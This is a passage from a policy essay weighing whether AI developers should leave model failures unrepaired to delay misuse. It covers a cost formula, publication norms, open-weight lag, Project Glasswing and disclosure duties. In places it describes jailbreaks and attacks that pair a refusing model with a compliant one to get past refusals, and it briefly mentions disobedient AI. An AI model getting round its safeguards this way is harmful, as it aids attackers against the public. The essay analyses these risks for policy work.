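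| Failure or cost | Effect on misuse | Whom it hurt | Could others supply the repair? | How long it lasted | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of following people and searching files | Blocked all but well-funded attempts | Historians, journalists | Yes, many sellers | Decades | Warrants, which bind only the government |
| Face recognition errors on darker skin | Mostly misfired | Innocent people, many of them Black | Yes, many companies | Still present, but shrinking | Bans and warrant rules |
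| Invented results in cyberattacks | Slowed attackers down | Programmers, network defenders | Yes, including downloadable models | About a year after Anthropic reported it | Refusals and account checks, unless attackers switch models |
| Failure on long tasks | Blocked attacks with many steps | Most customers | Yes, every leading developer | Still present where no program can check the work | Monitoring, on a company's own computers |
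| Worse answers after a jailbreak | Blocked some attempts, misled other attackers | Almost no honest users | Yes, by training a better model | About a year, from Nikolić and colleagues to Zhu and colleagues | Filters, which some jailbreaks get past |
| Viruses left out of Evo 2 | Blocked | People who study human viruses | Yes, anyone able to retrain it | Under a year for some viruses, as Wei and colleagues found | Vetted access, if nobody can download the model |
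| Unreliable AI in weapons | Misfired | Civilians | Yes, other suppliers | Armed forces used AI anyway | Laws requiring human control |
| Disobedience | Could block or misfire | Anyone relying on the system | Yes, most developers | Still present, but shrinking | Trained refusals, unless someone retrains the model |

In all eight cases, others could supply the repaired ability, so a developer who left the failure alone could delay misuse but not prevent it permanently. When a failure mostly causes misuse to misfire, even a delay is hard to defend, because innocent people stay at risk and few of the intended victims are any safer. Failures that block misuse are harder to judge, because a developer has to weigh the misuse that a delay prevents against what honest users lose in the meantime.

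### A rough sum

The following sum is only an illustration, since nobody can measure its terms for any of these cases. A developer has a repair ready and could wait t months before releasing it. Each month of waiting, the failure does direct harm H, such as sending innocent people to jail, and costs honest users a benefit B. The repair would enable misuse that does harm M each month, but waiting really prevents only a share r of that harm, because some people would get the ability elsewhere. Waiting is then worth

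t × (r × M − H − B) + D

where D is the lasting value of safeguards that people build because of the delay.

Suppose H = 2, B = 3 and M = 20, in any unit of harm, leaving out D for now. If r is 0.5, waiting prevents 10 units of misuse harm a month and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. If r is 0.2, waiting prevents only 4 units, for a net loss of 1. Waiting breaks even when r is 0.25, which is (H + B) / M. Waiting can therefore be wrong even when a developer is sure that the misuse would be terrible, if others would enable most of it anyway.

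Safeguards can reverse the second result. With r at 0.2, a six-month delay loses 6 units, but if defenders use those months to build a safeguard worth 10 units in the long run, the delay gains 4 units overall.

D is easy to overstate, though. If engineers would finish a new filter on the same date whether or not the developer waited, the filter adds nothing to D, because it will protect people from that date onwards either way and the sum already includes the misuse that the delay prevented before then. D includes only work that needs the head start, such as fixing a software flaw before an attacker can find it, or building in safeguards that a company would never add once its product was selling.

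### How much misuse a delay prevents

The most useful account of what determines r comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which asks when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The question had become pressing in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

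Withholding knowledge hinders only people who could use it and couldn't get it another way. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone". Publication makes little difference to a spy agency that could make the discovery itself, or to a petty thief who couldn't use it. In the sum, people who couldn't use the repair add nothing to M, and r is roughly the share of M that comes from people inside the zone. For example, if spy agencies that could make the repair themselves would do 60% of the harm, r can't be higher than 0.4.

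The case for leaving a failure alone also depends on what the developer withholds. A paper that describes a method mostly helps people with the skill to apply it, while finished code or a trained model helps people with much less skill, and a reliable agent that anyone can rent helps people with hardly any. A developer could therefore have good reason to delay a product but little reason to hide the research behind it. If few attackers could reach the research insight themselves, the developer could instead have good reason to hide the research but little reason to delay the product.

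Openness can also help defenders, provided that a defence exists and people can adopt it quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe's main example is software, where programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks of hearing about it and automatic updates then deliver the fix. Other weaknesses are much harder to remove. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of trusting voices they know. Much AI misuse exploits social habits like this one, so Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases.

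Since then, the case for openness about software has also weakened. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model turned public security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes the same problem. Somebody was probing a live server for a flaw in a web library minutes after Madhavapeddy posted the fix. A fix still helps defenders more in the end, but attackers may now be able to use it first.

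Attackers can also combine models, which makes r hard to estimate by testing one model at a time. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker ones that don't. The strong model did the difficult but innocent part of a task, and the weak model did the easy but harmful part. In one test, the task was to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused and Llama 2 70B usually couldn't write the program, so each succeeded less than 3% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, without a jailbreak. All of these models are now old, and GPT-4 graded the results, though grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

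This can mislead a developer in two ways. A repair may look dangerous to release when attackers can already get the same result by combining other models, in which case r is close to zero. Or a repaired model may look harmless because it refuses every bad request, even though it would supply the one hard step that attackers lack. Testing that model alone would then underestimate M. Jones and colleagues also found that success generally rose as either model improved, so an estimate can go out of date when an unrelated company releases a new model.

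Other developers usually catch up within months. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber skills as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These figures are based on test scores, so a specialised ability might spread faster or more slowly.

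The lag changes the calculation because r falls while the developer waits. In the example, suppose r falls steadily from 0.5 to zero over six months. The monthly gain from waiting starts at 5 units and reaches zero after three months, when r is 0.25. A developer who releases the repair then has gained 7.5 units in total, while one who waits all six months has gained nothing, because the losses in the second half cancel the gains in the first. The best delay can therefore be much shorter than the time others need to catch up.

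Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this reasoning. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication because another group will soon publish the same thing. If five companies can each release an ability, each can truthfully say that holding back alone would prevent no misuse. If all five reason this way, none will wait, even though waiting together might have prevented half the misuse.

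This is a good argument for seeking a shared rule but a weaker one for acting alone. A company that waits while its four rivals release the ability still imposes H and B on its own customers, and attackers turn to the rivals. Waiting makes sense if the company has a real chance of persuading the others to do the same, which is more likely in a small research community than among companies competing for customers in several countries.

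### Using the time gained

If a delay can last only a few months, much of its value depends on what people do in that time. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when the best models gain a dangerous ability, or when people can clearly see it coming, and ends when the ability becomes widely available.

Toner argues that trying to withhold an ability forever would be both intrusive and ineffective, because matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Building the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, so a government can keep track of who leads the field by watching a few huge computing centres. But to stop novices from getting help with a biological weapon, it has to control a fixed level of ability, which will eventually run on a home computer. Toner compares this to a world in which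 nuclear bombs need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

A short delay avoids most of that problem. Toner wants governments to use the delay to help hospitals and power companies prepare for AI-driven attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and invest in vaccines and disease monitoring. Better forecasting gives people more time to prepare, since they can start before the dangerous model exists. Toner accepts that this approach may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much more dangerous.

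*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) goes further and argues that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A phishing email is usually an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harmful part is the page it links to, which the model never sees. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites can flag that page. Similarly, someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials, grow cells and avoid infection, and most of the questions they would ask a model are about ordinary biology.

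External defences also work whichever model an attacker uses, which makes r much less important. Scanners that catch more phishing emails reduce M for every model, including those that a developer can't withhold. The developer can then release the repair sooner. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society", while developers keep the profits. A developer who releases a repair and tells hospitals to improve their security has shifted work to hospitals that didn't ask for it.

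Two years later they returned to the question in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They point out that for years automatic tools have found software flaws far faster than people can, and that these tools were free to everybody. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own code. The change was rough at first, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. Their view of restricting access to advanced models is close to Toner's: it might help in the short run, but they think it can buy a few months at most. They still worry that a government relying on restriction will neglect other measures, so that a single breakthrough in cheap training would leave people unprotected.

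Anthropic tried to use a delay this way with Project Glasswing, its release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company hoped to create "a permanent advantage for defenders", which would be a very large D.

The early results were mixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month, and that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic noted that it was still early and that its count probably missed some unannounced fixes.

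More time didn't help much. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record in November, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck is a security vendor, and the comparison is a little unfair, because in May Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of its findings to anyone who could fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders can see only the open-source part, which omits flaws that companies like Microsoft quietly fixed in their own products. Even so, if downloadable models trail by six or seven months in cyber skills, one should have nearly matched Mythos Preview by about the time of this count.

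The delay therefore seems to have helped most where the code's owner had staff to fix it. Finding flaws was no longer the slow part, and for volunteers the months of restricted access mostly produced a longer list of flaws to fix. Paying maintainers might have added more to D than finding another ten thousand flaws. Some of the progress didn't depend on the delay, since Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public.

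It is also unclear how much misuse the delay prevented. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could have used those other models, and r was low. The tests that Anthropic cites suggest otherwise, since Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. But completing an attack is a different skill from finding flaws, so both claims could be partly right.

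Toner's approach doesn't apply to every failure. Toner assumes that people can adapt to a new threat as they have to earlier ones, but is much less confident of this for AI systems that might take power themselves. Delaying work on making AI obedient would help only if the delay led to better institutions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider good governance essential to reducing the risk from aligned AI, but a legislature may need years to provide it, and in that time a disobedient system could do more harm than an obedient one.

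### People who never chose the risk

Like the earlier algebra for misfires, the sum doesn't account for who bears the harm. Someone who chooses an unreliable program can weigh its faults against its price, but an innocent man jailed because of a false match didn't choose the program.

One response is to give direct harm to such people a larger weight, w. Each month is then worth

r × M − w × H − B

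In the example with r at 0.5, this is 7 − 2w, so the gain disappears once harm to bystanders counts three and a half times as much as other harm. But the victims of misuse usually haven't chosen their risk either, so a weight for lack of choice would have to apply to most of M as well. A family whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack has as strong a claim as the man in jail. The stronger reason to treat him differently is that the developer knows the failure is hurting people like him now, while the prevented misuse is only an estimate, and he will have suffered for nothing if it is wrong.

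Philosophers have a related objection to "levelling down", or making some people worse off without making anyone better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) shows that many methods for making software fair do this. If a program finds 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 80% in another, a developer could equalise the rates by making it miss more cancers in the first group. Some patients would die, and nobody in the second group would be healthier.

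Leaving a failure alone isn't levelling down if it prevents misuse, because then somebody gains. But if r is close to zero, honest users lose and nobody gains, so the objection applies. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to wait. A vague hope that the failure inconveniences criminals isn't enough, particularly when the failure harms a group that already gets worse service.

Mittelstadt and colleagues make an exception for levelling down that is temporary and meant to force a repair. A police force that switched off its cameras until they worked equally well for everyone would qualify if it used the pause to fix them. They also prefer minimum standards to equal error rates. For face recognition, such a standard would forbid police to use any system until its false match rate was low enough for the group it serves worst. The limit would have to depend on the use, because the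 same error does far more damage in a murder inquiry than in a photo album. A rule like this removes the harm before anyone decides whether the failure had some protective value.

### Withholding a repair and removing an ability

Leaving a failure unrepaired results in the same harm and lost benefit as creating one on purpose, but many people would still judge the two differently. If an update removes an ability that a doctor relies on, the doctor is worse off than before and may have already reorganised a clinic around the model, whereas a doctor who never had the ability has lost only an opportunity. A developer who removes an ability also takes a more direct part in any resulting harm.

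These are reasons for caution about removing an ability people already use. They are much weaker before a release, when nobody depends on the ability yet. When Arc deliberately left viruses out of Evo 2's training data, no virologist lost a tool they were already using.

Deliberate removal can also be fairer than leaving a failure alone, which can seem more modest but do far more harm. Removal can burden a single field of research, as Arc's did, instead of everyone who uses the model.

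The difference between leaving a failure alone and deliberately weakening a model shrinks once a repair exists. A company that has finished a better model but keeps selling the old one is deciding what its customers get, just as much as a company that weakens a model. It can't say that the failure is merely how the technology works. A safety researcher who chooses another project because a repair looks dangerous is in a different position, because nobody has the repair yet and others are still free to look for it.

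Whether a developer is honest about a model's failure matters more than whether it caused the failure or left it in place. A customer who knows that a model lacks a skill can use something else or hire an expert. If the developer secretly weakens the model, or keeps quiet about a failure it has decided to leave, the customer may go on trusting wrong answers, which increases H for a reason unrelated to preventing misuse.

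### Telling people about a known failure

A developer who leaves a failure alone can still tell people about it. Telling them usually reduces H, because users can check the results or avoid the tasks the system does badly. It may also help attackers a little. A hacker who reads that a model invents passwords will know to test them, but would have learned this from the first failed login anyway.

An organisation can also disclose a failure without revealing how to repair it. If a police force announces that its software confuses Black women with one another far more often than it confuses white men, this doesn't help anyone fix or misuse the software, but it does help a defence lawyer challenge a match. Keeping quiet about a failure that hurts bystanders mainly protects the organisation using the system.

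Security flaws are harder, because knowing about the flaw may be all an attacker needs. Anthropic follows the software industry's convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. Madhavapeddy found that agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of the flaw, so even a vague warning may now reveal too much. A developer can still warn users to switch off a feature, but there is less time between the warning and the first attack.

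Withholding details also prevents outsiders from checking whether the delay is worthwhile. Schneier complained that Anthropic's report on its project amounted to "trust us". A company that keeps a model for selected partners has an obvious motive to exaggerate both the model's danger and the good the company is doing in the meantime. Independent reviewers who see the evidence in confidence could test both claims without publishing anything useful to attackers. They could also ask when the delay will end, which the developer should be able to answer if r is falling month by month.

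Existing law doesn't settle what developers owe the public when they leave a failure alone. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that US state laws may be badly suited to some AI incidents, and that the European duty to report them also has key limitations. Because incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, a developer who knows about a failure and decides to wait may have nothing to report until it hurts someone.
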